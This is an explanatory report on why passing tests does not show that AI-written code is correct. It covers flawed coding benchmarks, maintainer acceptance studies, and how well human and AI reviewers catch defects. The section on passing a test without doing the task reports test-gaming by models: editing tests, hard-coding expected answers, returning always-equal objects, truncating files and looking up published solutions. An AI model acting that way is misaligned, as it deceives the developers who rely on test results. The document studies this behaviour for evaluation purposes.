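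ProgramBench also gives agents a finished program that shows the right output for any input. Most software projects have no such program, so someone has to decide what the software should do in each case. An agent that guesses wrong can write code that runs without errors but doesn't do what the developer wanted.

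## Why is passing the tests not enough?

Tests show how a program behaves on the inputs that somebody chose, so a wrong program can pass them. In the 2022 study, one of Copilot's suggestions for quick sort worked like this:

```python
def quick_sort(items):
    left = sorted(items[0::2])     # positions 0, 2, 4, ...
    right = sorted(items[1::2])    # positions 1, 3, 5, ...
    return left + right
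```

A real quick sort picks one item, puts smaller items on one side of it and larger ones on the other, then sorts each side the same way. This code divides the list by position instead, so a number in the first half can be larger than one in the second. It sorts [1, 3, 2, 4] correctly but turns [3, 1, 2, 4] into [2, 3, 1, 4].

With four different numbers, the code works only if the two smallest start in the first and third places, as they do in 4 of the 24 possible orderings. It also handles an empty list, a single item and a list of identical items correctly. A tester who tried those three edge cases and [1, 3, 2, 4] would find nothing wrong. A tester who tried three randomly ordered lists of four different numbers would still miss the bug about one time in 216.

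Moradi Dakhel and colleagues recognized that this code was faulty and counted only about 17% of Copilot's quick sort suggestions as correct in each trial.

### What tests leave out

Programs written by people also fail on inputs that nobody tested. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a bug in Django's rule for valid usernames. The rule allowed letters, digits and a few symbols, but also accepted a line break at the end of a name. Tests with `alice` and `alice!` would both give the expected result. The bug could also be a security risk, since two accounts might have names that look identical on screen.

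Ordinary tests easily miss security problems because they check what a program should do for normal users, while an attacker looks for an input that makes it do something else. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), an automated audit found a vulnerability in code from an existing open-source project. Human reviewers confirmed it and reported it to the project's maintainers.

Tests that check only a function's output also miss wasted work. Another Django bug in OpenAI's article made the login function search the database even when there was no username to look for. The function correctly found no user, so such a test would pass both the wasteful version and the repaired one.

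Sometimes nobody has decided what the program should do. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for a program that could save its output to a file when the user typed something like `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`. The request did not mention file names that contain a colon, and many agents' programs could not handle them. A tester cannot write a fair test for this case until someone decides how the program should treat such names.

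Two programs can also behave identically but differ in how easy they are to change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, asked agents to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and sent the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if a developer later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings would reach the file.

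### How often passing code is wrong

Models' scores have repeatedly fallen when researchers checked their programs more thoroughly. *EvalPlus* (2023) gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests, and some programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. Yao and colleagues cite a later manual review of one agent's results on SWE-bench, the larger problem set from which SWE-bench Verified comes. The agent's success rate fell from 12.47% to 3.97% when the reviewers excluded solutions that had passed only because the tests were weak or the answer had leaked.

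Tests written in advance catch only the mistakes their writers foresee. Yao and colleagues instead examine each program that has already passed. One agent splits the request into requirements and writes a new test for each one the program appears to break. A test counts only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it. If the submitted program fails the test, a second agent checks, without relying on the reference solution, whether the request requires the tested behavior.

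In one task, an agent had to let users assign values to part of an array. Its code copied the values one at a time, which worked when they came from a separate array. But suppose a user reverses [10, 20, 30] by assigning the array to itself in reverse order. The code first writes 10 over the 30 in the last place, so the 30 is lost before it can be copied to the first place. The result is [10, 20, 10] instead of [30, 20, 10]. The official tests never assigned an array to itself.

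Across five benchmarks, agents passed the official tests in 4,487 of 8,862 attempts. Yao and colleagues found that 1,545 of those successes (34.4%) broke a requirement of the task. Counting these as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. Three of the benchmarks were designed specifically to avoid weak tests.

The 34.4% figure depends partly on how strictly the second agent reads the request, and a broken requirement may affect few users. On the other hand, the method cannot detect a mistake that the reference solution also makes, because the researchers discard any new test that the reference fails.

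### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also reject correct programs. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems that software engineers had already checked for unfair tests. OpenAI audited 138 of them that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the audited problems.

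In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required the code to be written in a particular way. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool show the types of a program's variables. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, which wasn't mentioned in the description. A solution that did the same job with a differently named function failed before its behavior was tested.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One problem came from a code change that had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The description mentioned only one of them, but the tests checked all three, so models often fixed that bug and still failed.

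The flawed problems make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark, even if every problem outside the audit is sound. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. A model that solved every sound problem and no flawed one would score at most 84%, yet one model tested in 2026 reached 89.4%. That model probably passed some flawed problems by guessing or remembering what the tests required. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 remembered such details. In one problem, the tests required an option called `edit_only` that the description did not specify, and the model recalled it from Django's release notes.

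OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, while a separate review by engineers counted 249. Many tests were too strict, but for 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers most often chose weak tests as the problem. Strict tests can make a score too low and weak tests can make it too high, and these errors need not cancel out.

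### Would a maintainer accept the change?

A project's maintainers decide which changes to accept, and they consider more than whether the tests pass. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 pull requests that AI models had written to solve problems in SWE-bench Verified. The code came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

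The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every result by that figure. For example, it would report a 34% acceptance rate as 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate for the models' changes was about 24 percentage points below the models' test pass rate. Without it, the gap was about 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests.

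Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different code or did not solve the reported problem, despite passing the tests. Claude Opus 4's changes were accepted only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of Opus 4's failures were due to code quality alone.

The study does not show that the models were unable to write acceptable code, because they had only one attempt, while human developers can usually revise their code after a reviewer comments. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The review was lenient in one respect, since METR told the maintainers not to reject a change for lacking new tests.

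FrontierCode includes the maintainer's standard in its score. Lu and colleagues worked with more than 20 open-source developers, who each spent over 40 hours per task turning their judgment into a list of criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet for a maintainer to accept it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on the criteria it meets, weighted by importance.

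Several of the checks address weaknesses of ordinary tests. A language model can adapt the tests to the agent's function names, so that a correct solution does not fail because of a name. Other checks limit which files the agent may change. The grading software runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail, because a test that passes before the repair is not evidence that the repair worked. Before using a task, its author checks that the grading rejects a deliberately wrong solution and accepts an unusual but correct one.

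Version 2.0, which Cognition released in October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on requirements that an agent should infer. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
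| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Models with similar scores on the older version are much further apart on the new one. The new version introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria at the same time, so the scores do not show which of them widened the gap. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

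A score of 49.1% does not mean that maintainers would accept 49.1% of the model's changes. At least 49.1% of the attempts must have cleared every blocker, and probably more did, because no solution can score more than 100% and failing any blocker reduces the score to zero. The tasks are also deliberately hard, so the score is weak evidence of how the model handles routine changes. Cognition sells its own coding agent, Devin, and keeps the original FrontierCode tasks private to stop models from training on them, so outsiders cannot easily check the grading.

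### Passing a test without doing the task

Developers often train models by rewarding them when their code passes tests. This can also reward code that passes without doing what the tests are meant to check. In one case that Yao and colleagues describe, a test required one compressed file to be smaller than another. The agent's code cut off the end of the first file until it was one byte shorter than the second. The test passed, but no program could open the damaged file.

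In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models cheat to pass tests. They altered tests to contradict the written task, for example by changing a correct expected result of 2 to 3. They told the models to follow the written task and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any model that passed must have broken those instructions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks, but only 2.9% of the altered LiveCodeBench tasks, which are shorter and self-contained. In a second version, two tests required different results for the same input, and GPT-5 passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that checked for a test's input and returned the expected answer, or that counted calls to a function to give a different answer the second time. Another method was to return an object that compared as equal to anything.

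These rates do not measure how often models cheat in ordinary work, where a correct program can usually pass the tests. Developers can also reduce cheating considerably. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time under looser prompts that did not tell it what to do about a faulty test, and 1% of the time under the strict prompt. The strict prompt was not enough on SWE-bench, but letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help lowered its rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, although the models then solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them but not from writing code to fit them.

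Newer models still look for shortcuts. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every model tested tried to recover the answers to hard, unseen problems from places such as the project's history, even though the answers were not there. Some agents in ProgramBench trials also looked up the original source code. FrontierCode 1.1 guards against this by giving a score of zero to runs that consult a published solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page.

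A program can pass the tests an agent sees and fail others even if the agent didn't cheat. In *SpecBench* (2026), agents scored almost perfectly on visible tests of individual features but worse on hidden tests of whether the whole system worked in realistic use. The gap was smaller for stronger models but never disappeared. *SpecBench* treats this gap as a measure of cheating, but *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that failing hidden tests does not in itself show that an agent cheated. The agent may have honestly built features that work separately and then failed to make them work together.

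### What stronger tests can catch

Software can generate far more test inputs than a person would write. These cover many cases that would otherwise go untested, including those that expose a mismatch between functions. They also make cheating harder, because an agent cannot hard-code answers for inputs it has not seen. But generated inputs cannot supply a requirement that nobody has stated or show whether the code will be easy to change.

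In property-based testing, the programmer states a rule that every output must satisfy, and the computer checks it on many random inputs. A sorting function must return its items in ascending order without adding or losing any. The faulty quick sort satisfies this rule for only one in 252 orderings of ten different numbers, so a few random lists would almost certainly expose it. But the rule has to be complete. If it required only ascending order, a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

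The same method works on functions in combination. On the games website, every score on the list should be findable after sorting:

```python
for _ in range(1000):
    scores = random.sample(range(100), 10)
    ranked = sort_scores(scores)
    for score in scores:
        assert find(ranked, score) is not None
```

This test fails on the first list because the search finds only the score where it starts. But random inputs expose a bug only if they include the kind that triggers it. A test of Django's username rule that generated names from only letters and digits would never produce a line break.

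Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of random or damaged inputs and checks for crashes, endless loops and misuse of memory. It is good at finding security holes of those kinds and needs no description of the right answer. Without that description, however, it would miss the faulty quick sort, which returns a wrongly ordered list without crashing.

A third method is to run the new program and a trusted one on the same inputs and compare the results. This suits a rewrite, where the old program is available, or a sorting function, which a programmer can compare with Python's `sorted`. The method is harder to use when a task has several acceptable solutions. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier study that compared agents' repairs with the official ones. Its reviewers could confirm that the agent's repair was wrong in only 28.6% of the cases where the two repairs behaved differently, and could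 not judge most of the others.

The trusted program may also be wrong. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the project's original change. When Cognition reviewed the original changes, it often found subtle cases they did not handle.

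## How well do people catch errors in generated code?

People often miss errors in code that looks finished and passes its tests. In a 2026 experiment, programmers who checked a coding agent's work fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects, and they were usually confident about the ones they missed. The most skilled participants did best but still missed more than 40% of the defects, and a second experiment found no sign that experience helped. The 2022 Copilot study's conclusion that experts can recognise and reject faulty suggestions therefore seems too optimistic.

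### Reviewing a scheduling program

Suppose a model writes this function for activity selection, the 2022 study's task of finding the largest set of activities that do not overlap:

```python
def select_activities(activities):
    chosen = []
    free_from = 0
    for start, end in sorted(activities):
        if start >= free_from:
            chosen.append((start, end))
            free_from = end
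    return chosen
```

The function goes through the activities in order of start time and keeps each one that begins after the last chosen activity has ended. The code is short and tidy, and the activities it returns never overlap. But given (1, 10), (2, 3) and (4, 5), it takes (1, 10) first, which rules out the other two, even though they form the largest set that doesn't overlap. It would find them if it sorted the activities by finish time, using `sorted(activities, key=lambda a: a[1])`.

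To suspect the bug, a reviewer has to remember that the request was for the largest set without overlaps, not just any set without overlaps. The reviewer also has to know that Python sorts pairs by their first item, because the code never mentions sorting by start time. Someone who knows the standard algorithm will expect the code to sort by finish time and notice that it doesn't.

A reviewer who has forgotten the algorithm can still work out whether to sort the activities by start time or finish time. In any largest set of non-overlapping activities, the first can be replaced with the activity that finishes earliest of all. The replacement ends no later than the original, so it cannot clash with the rest, and the set stays the same size. Choosing the earliest finish is therefore always safe, and the same reasoning applies to the time that remains. The argument fails for the earliest start,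 because that activity may be long and clash with several others. A good test input therefore includes a long activity that starts early and overlaps several others.

Many sensible tests would miss the bug. If no activity starts before another and ends after it, sorting by start time also puts the finish times in order, so the version that sorts by start time finds as large a set as the one that sorts by finish time. A test with a thousand one-hour lessons would therefore never expose the bug. Even including a long early activity may not be enough, since both versions choose one activity from (1, 10) and (2, 3). Random tests that checked only whether the chosen activities overlap would pass every time. The tester would have to compare the size of the result with a trusted answer, such as one found by trying every subset of a short list.

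### Defects that the checks missed

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people notice such errors. Thirty-six participants aged 19 to 35 each completed six short Python tasks with an agent that wrote one function per task. The function was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in two others, and had a silent defect that the checks missed in the remaining two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, and participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and question the agent.

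Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, and it was higher among participants who rated their Python skills more highly.

| Self-rated skill | Participants | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

Beginners fixed 2 of 12 defects, while advanced programmers fixed 8 of 14. This is some of the most direct evidence that expertise helps, but both groups were very small. The participants' average age was 25, so even the advanced group probably included few people with long experience of reviewing code. Experience with AI agents was not associated with better results.

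Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was right. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they had failed to fix a silent defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Checking code and repairing defects both take time, so the difference does not show how many more defects people would catch if they spent longer.

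A recent failure may briefly make people more careful. When a silent defect came right after a task with failing checks, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. However, those 11 cases came from only six people, and overall, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. Results improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after Dissanayake and colleagues had shown participants how their earlier solutions had done. Practice may explain part of that improvement.

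### Do experts catch more than novices?

Direct comparisons of experts and novices are rare. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of AI-written pull requests, calls for controlled and field studies of reviewers' fatigue, trust in AI and skill development.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) looked for an effect of experience and did not find one. They recruited 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. Each participant saw correct functions with assertions that a model had written about the functions' results, and had to say whether each assertion was right.

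The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. They were equally confident in both cases. Neither their programming experience nor their experience with assertions predicted their accuracy.

In one example, a function returns the distinct values that two lists share, in order. The incorrect assertion rebuilds the answer from the first list but does not remove duplicates. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion expects [1, 1] and raises an error. Only 10% of the participants who judged this assertion saw that it was wrong, while 92% accepted a correct assertion for the same function.

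As with the scheduling program, the error becomes obvious once a reviewer thinks of the right input, here a list with a repeated value. But reviewers may not look for such an input unless they already have doubts. Kaufman and Murali also asked ten programmers to think aloud as they worked. When they rejected an assertion, the programmers often used a counterexample, but usually to confirm an existing suspicion.

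For a function that matches brackets, 82% of participants spotted the incorrect assertion, but only 18% accepted the correct one. Some errors therefore came from the difficulty of particular examples rather than from a general tendency to trust the model.

The two experiments do not necessarily conflict. Judging a one-line assertion by reading it is different from checking a runnable function, and advanced programmers may gain more from being able to test a suspicion. The effect of skill in the smaller experiment may also have been partly due to chance. Neither experiment tested specialists on code from their own field, where expertise should help most.

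Novices may have a more basic problem, because they cannot judge code they do not understand. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners understood what was being asked in 59.3% of 160 tasks but understood the model's code in only 32.5%. They did significantly worse when the code contained bugs. The experiment had no expert comparison group.

Earlier evidence of overconfidence comes from a security study, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). People with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, 36% of those with the assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others. In this attack, someone types database commands into an input field and the program runs them.

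That assistant used a version of Codex, so the figures may not apply to current models. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of later security experiments as mixed. In its pilot, eight doctoral students repaired vulnerable programs. Two of the repairs made without AI passed the ordinary tests but failed the security tests, while none of the repairs made with AI did. With so few participants, the difference could easily be due to chance.

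### Why reviewers miss errors

Generated code often looks right, as the scheduling program does, and people may trust it too readily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People may miss signs of an error or assume the system's judgment is better than their own.

Explanations from the model do not reliably help people catch errors. In the assertion experiment, comments describing an assertion did not improve accuracy overall, even when they were exact. Incomplete comments, which left out part of what the assertion required, made participants more confident than no comment did. Participants were also less accurate with incomplete comments than with exact ones.

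Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code may not help much either. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code, some of it labeled as AI-generated, though people had written all of it. The reviewers looked at labeled code for up to 60% longer, but their eye movements did not suggest that they read it more thoroughly. The researchers did not measure how many bugs the reviewers found.

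Who submits the code can also influence reviewers. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 447 Microsoft engineers. They rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when it was attributed to a senior engineer, but a note that the author had used AI did not affect their ratings. A faulty change might therefore get an easier review if a senior colleague submits it, even if an agent wrote it. Some participants left no comments on programs with deliberate bugs, so Butler and colleagues eventually required at least one comment.

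Large changes make careful reading harder. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for software engineering leaders. In the survey, 67% said that pull requests had grown, and 45% named review capacity as the single biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

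Most respondents (82%) said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understood a change's intent without understanding every detail, and another 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. A reviewer who understands only the intent of the scheduling program would probably approve it, because it chooses activities that don't overlap, which is most of what it was meant to do.

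CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if customers believe that human reviewers cannot keep up. The answers are also opinions, and the experiments show that confidence is a poor measure of accuracy. The 26% figure therefore does not show how well either the confident respondents or the other 74% understood the code.

Someone who did not write the code also lacks the knowledge gained by writing it. When an agent writes a change, perhaps nobody has that knowledge. Only 18% of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system. Without that context, a reviewer may not know whether the scheduling program will handle one-hour lessons or bookings that can last all day.

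Reviewing AI-generated code can also take more work. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-generated code than over human-written code. This extra work could tire reviewers and make them less careful, but there is little direct evidence on whether it does.

Developers often do not read generated code in full. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of developers, only 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Almost all (99.1%) had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Because a single instance was enough to count, this figure does not measure how often reviews miss bugs.

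Human review is also inconsistent, but the problems reviewers miss do not always matter. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, used AI to turn 12 reviewers' past comments on one open-source project into 57 checks, then applied the checks to about 500 recently merged pull requests, some by developers who used AI and some by developers who didn't. The checks found about 700 problems, 71% of which neither human reviewers nor review software had mentioned. Most pull requests (92%) had exactly one human reviewer, so there was usually no second person to notice what the first had missed.

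Cate then traced 345 of the unmentioned problems to see whether developers later had to repair the same lines. They did in 20 cases, compared with about 17 for similar new code without a known problem. The follow-up lasted at most 42 days and would not have detected code that was merely hard to change. Still, the result suggests that the share of missed problems can overstate the harm. Many of the 57 checks concerned style and missing tests, whereas the hidden defects in the experiment with the coding agent made the program give wrong answers.

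### Does relying on AI erode the skills that review needs?

If expertise helps people find errors, AI could make review worse over time by preventing programmers from gaining it. Shen and Tamkin tested this in a randomized experiment supported by a fellowship program at Anthropic (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026). They asked 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, to complete two tasks with it. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

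The two groups took about the same time, but participants with the AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill closest to finding errors in a review. Participants without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them on their own, which probably taught them more.

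How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
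| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who tried to understand the code scored about as well as those without AI, and those who asked only about concepts finished nearly as quickly as those who had the assistant write everything. But each group was very small, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or capable to begin with.

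The experiment measured what people learned about one new library in roughly half an hour. It does not show that experienced programmers lose skills they already have, or that the difference would last for months. The effect could be larger with a modern agent, which needs less involvement from the programmer than a chat assistant does.

There seems to be no direct replication of Shen and Tamkin's study yet. Their pilot with 20 other people also found lower quiz scores with AI. Such experiments are hard to run online. In two earlier pilots, at least a quarter of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

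Related studies suggest that the effect depends on whether AI replaces a person's own effort. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who put more independent effort into logic puzzles improved more. How many times they asked AI for help made no measurable difference once the researchers accounted for this effort and initial ability.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed stronger signs of replacing practice with AI tended to improve more slowly, except those linked to elite student competitions. The study inferred AI use from patterns in users' activity, so it cannot establish that AI slowed their improvement.

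In the survey for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, 28.4% of developers felt that their skills were eroding. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups, while records of AI use cover millions of conversations but mostly show people using skills they already have. To preserve students' practice in review, teachers of a programming course described in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) put small bugs into AI-generated code, which students then had to inspect, test and repair.

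### Did Amazon require senior approval?

The best-known case of a company requiring experts to approve AI-assisted code is disputed. In March 2026, after several failures of Amazon's shopping website, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's summary of that report described senior engineers as human filters for AI-generated code.

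Amazon denies reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed incorrect advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

Internal documents described in the press suggest the company was more concerned than this. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a document for a meeting about the failures originally listed changes made with generative AI as a factor, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. A senior vice president also wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site.

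NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical Amazon systems, during which engineers had to get two reviews before deploying a change. Unlike senior approval of AI-assisted code, this rule depends on the system's importance and apparently also applies to code written by hand. Amazon has publicly confirmed only a narrower measure, mandatory peer review for access to live systems. It introduced this after a separate failure in its cloud business in December 2025, which it blames on a misconfigured access setting and not on AI.

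The experiments give some support to such rules but also suggest limits. The advanced programmers in the experiment with silent defects fixed 57% of them. Two such reviewers working independently would together catch about 82% (1 − 0.43²), but reviewers tend to miss the same errors, so the actual figure would probably be lower. On the hardest task, where participants fixed the defect only 8% of the time, two independent reviewers would catch it about 15% of the time. Requiring a senior engineer to review every AI-assisted change would also add work for people whose time is already scarce.

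Teams would use that time more selectively if they assigned reviews by risk. Harjot Gill, the head of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that changes to payments, access permissions, database structure and shared interfaces should go to an engineer responsible for that area, whoever wrote the code. Gill said most low-risk changes at CodeRabbit go out without human review. But someone has to recognise which changes are risky, and 68% of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers did not consistently know which ones needed closer attention.

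## Can AI reviewers or formal proofs replace expert review?

AI reviewers and formal proofs can each do part of an expert's work, but neither can determine what a program should do. In a 2026 study from Microsoft, most developers said AI had made their reviews better and faster, yet those who used it found it no easier to keep up with the flow of changes. A formal proof can rule out certain bugs for every input it covers, but it shows only that the code meets its specification. Someone still has to judge whether the specification is right.

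The main argument against having experts read all new code is that there is too much of it. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) takes the figure in its title from a securities filing by Anthropic. The code each engineer contributed per day had also risen to more than 45 times its 2024 level. If an engineer's daily output took a colleague 15 minutes to review in 2024, today's would take more than 11 hours at the same pace.

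### Reading everything, some of it or none

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), the Microsoft study, describes a dispute over whether humans should review code. At one extreme, guidelines from OWASP, which publishes advice on software security, and Debian, which maintains a free operating system, require human review of every change. They cite security and the need for a person to be responsible. At the other, StrongDM, a company that makes access-management software, forbids human review of its agents' code. Many developers take a position in between, wanting experts to review only what machines cannot settle.

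Automatic tests miss many defects, which is the best evidence for reading all the code. When agents wrote extra tests for programs that had already passed, they found a broken requirement in about a third of the programs. METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass. One engineer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written repair that fixed its bug but would have broken the way people nearly always view their mail. The team realized this only after the change had been merged. Reading code is also unreliable, since programmers in the experiment with hidden defects fixed only 39% of them.

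Formal proofs are the main argument for selective review, because a proof checker can settle some questions for every input and leave people much less to read. The evidence for skipping review entirely is that StrongDM's team has built working software this way, but the company's account gives no figures for defects.

### How AI reviewers work

An AI reviewer is a language model that receives a proposed change, often with its description and some of the surrounding code, and writes comments on specific lines. It may run automatically on every pull request, or a developer may start it with reusable instructions that include the project's rules. Some developers run several agents on one change and have another agent rank their findings.

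For the scheduling program that sorted activities by start time, a useful comment would point to the sorting line and give (1, 10), (2, 3) and (4, 5) as a counterexample, which a person could run in seconds. A comment that only advised checking unusual inputs would leave the person to find both the faulty line and an input that exposes the error.

An AI reviewer can save time only if enough of its warnings are right. Suppose it examines 100 changes, ten of which contain a bug. It flags eight of the ten, along with 18 of the 90 sound changes. It has caught 80% of the bugs, but 18 of its 26 warnings are false, and someone has to investigate all 26. Telling it to report only high-confidence problems would reduce the false alarms but probably let more bugs through.

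AI reviewers can find bugs that ordinary tools miss. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways to find logic bugs with models. These bugs break a program's implicit rules but rarely cause a crash or other failure that automated tools detect. The simplest methods worked best, so an elaborate system of agents is not necessarily a better reviewer.

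A model that reviews its own code may repeat the misreading that caused the bug. If it read "the largest set of activities that do not overlap" as any set without overlaps, it would approve the faulty scheduling program. A new conversation removes the model's earlier reasoning, but the model may still misread the request in the same way.

Using a different model as the reviewer helps only if the two models make different mistakes. All six models in one of the earlier studies failed the same HumanEval problem because they confused it with a more familiar task about brackets. Some of the engineers Newman and colleagues interviewed also found that extra agents or repeated passes sometimes caught the same issues.

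### What developers at Microsoft reported

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had heavy review loads, and then surveyed a random sample in July and August 2026. They received 2,590 usable responses, from 9% of the people they invited. Of the respondents who answered questions about AI review, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. 68% said it had sped up their reviews and 11% said it had slowed them down.

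The same developers often ran into problems with it:

| Problem with AI review | Developers who met it at least half the time |
|---|---|
| It missed some important issues | 54% |
| Its comments were too long or complex | 53% |
| They worried that relying on it had made their own review insufficient | 46% |
| It made trivial criticisms | 42% |
| Its comments were inaccurate | 35% |
| Its comments were hard or slow to verify | 28% |

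These are impressions, so the 35% figure does not mean that 35% of the comments were wrong. Developers can count a missed issue only if somebody notices it.

Developers who had themselves used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with pull requests than those who had not. None of the study's four measures of AI use was associated with less difficulty.

This association does not show that AI review makes the problem worse. A developer who receives 30 pull requests a week has more reason to try AI review than one who receives five, and could still be busier even after AI saves them several hours. Only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review, so there was almost no one to compare the rest with.

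AI review may also save time on each change while the number of changes grows. If it cuts the time per pull request by 30% and the number of pull requests doubles, total review time still rises by 40%. Changes have also become harder to review, according to the survey. 60% of respondents said large pull requests had become more common, and 13% said they had become less common. For subtly incorrect code, the figures were 40% and 26%.

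### The software factory

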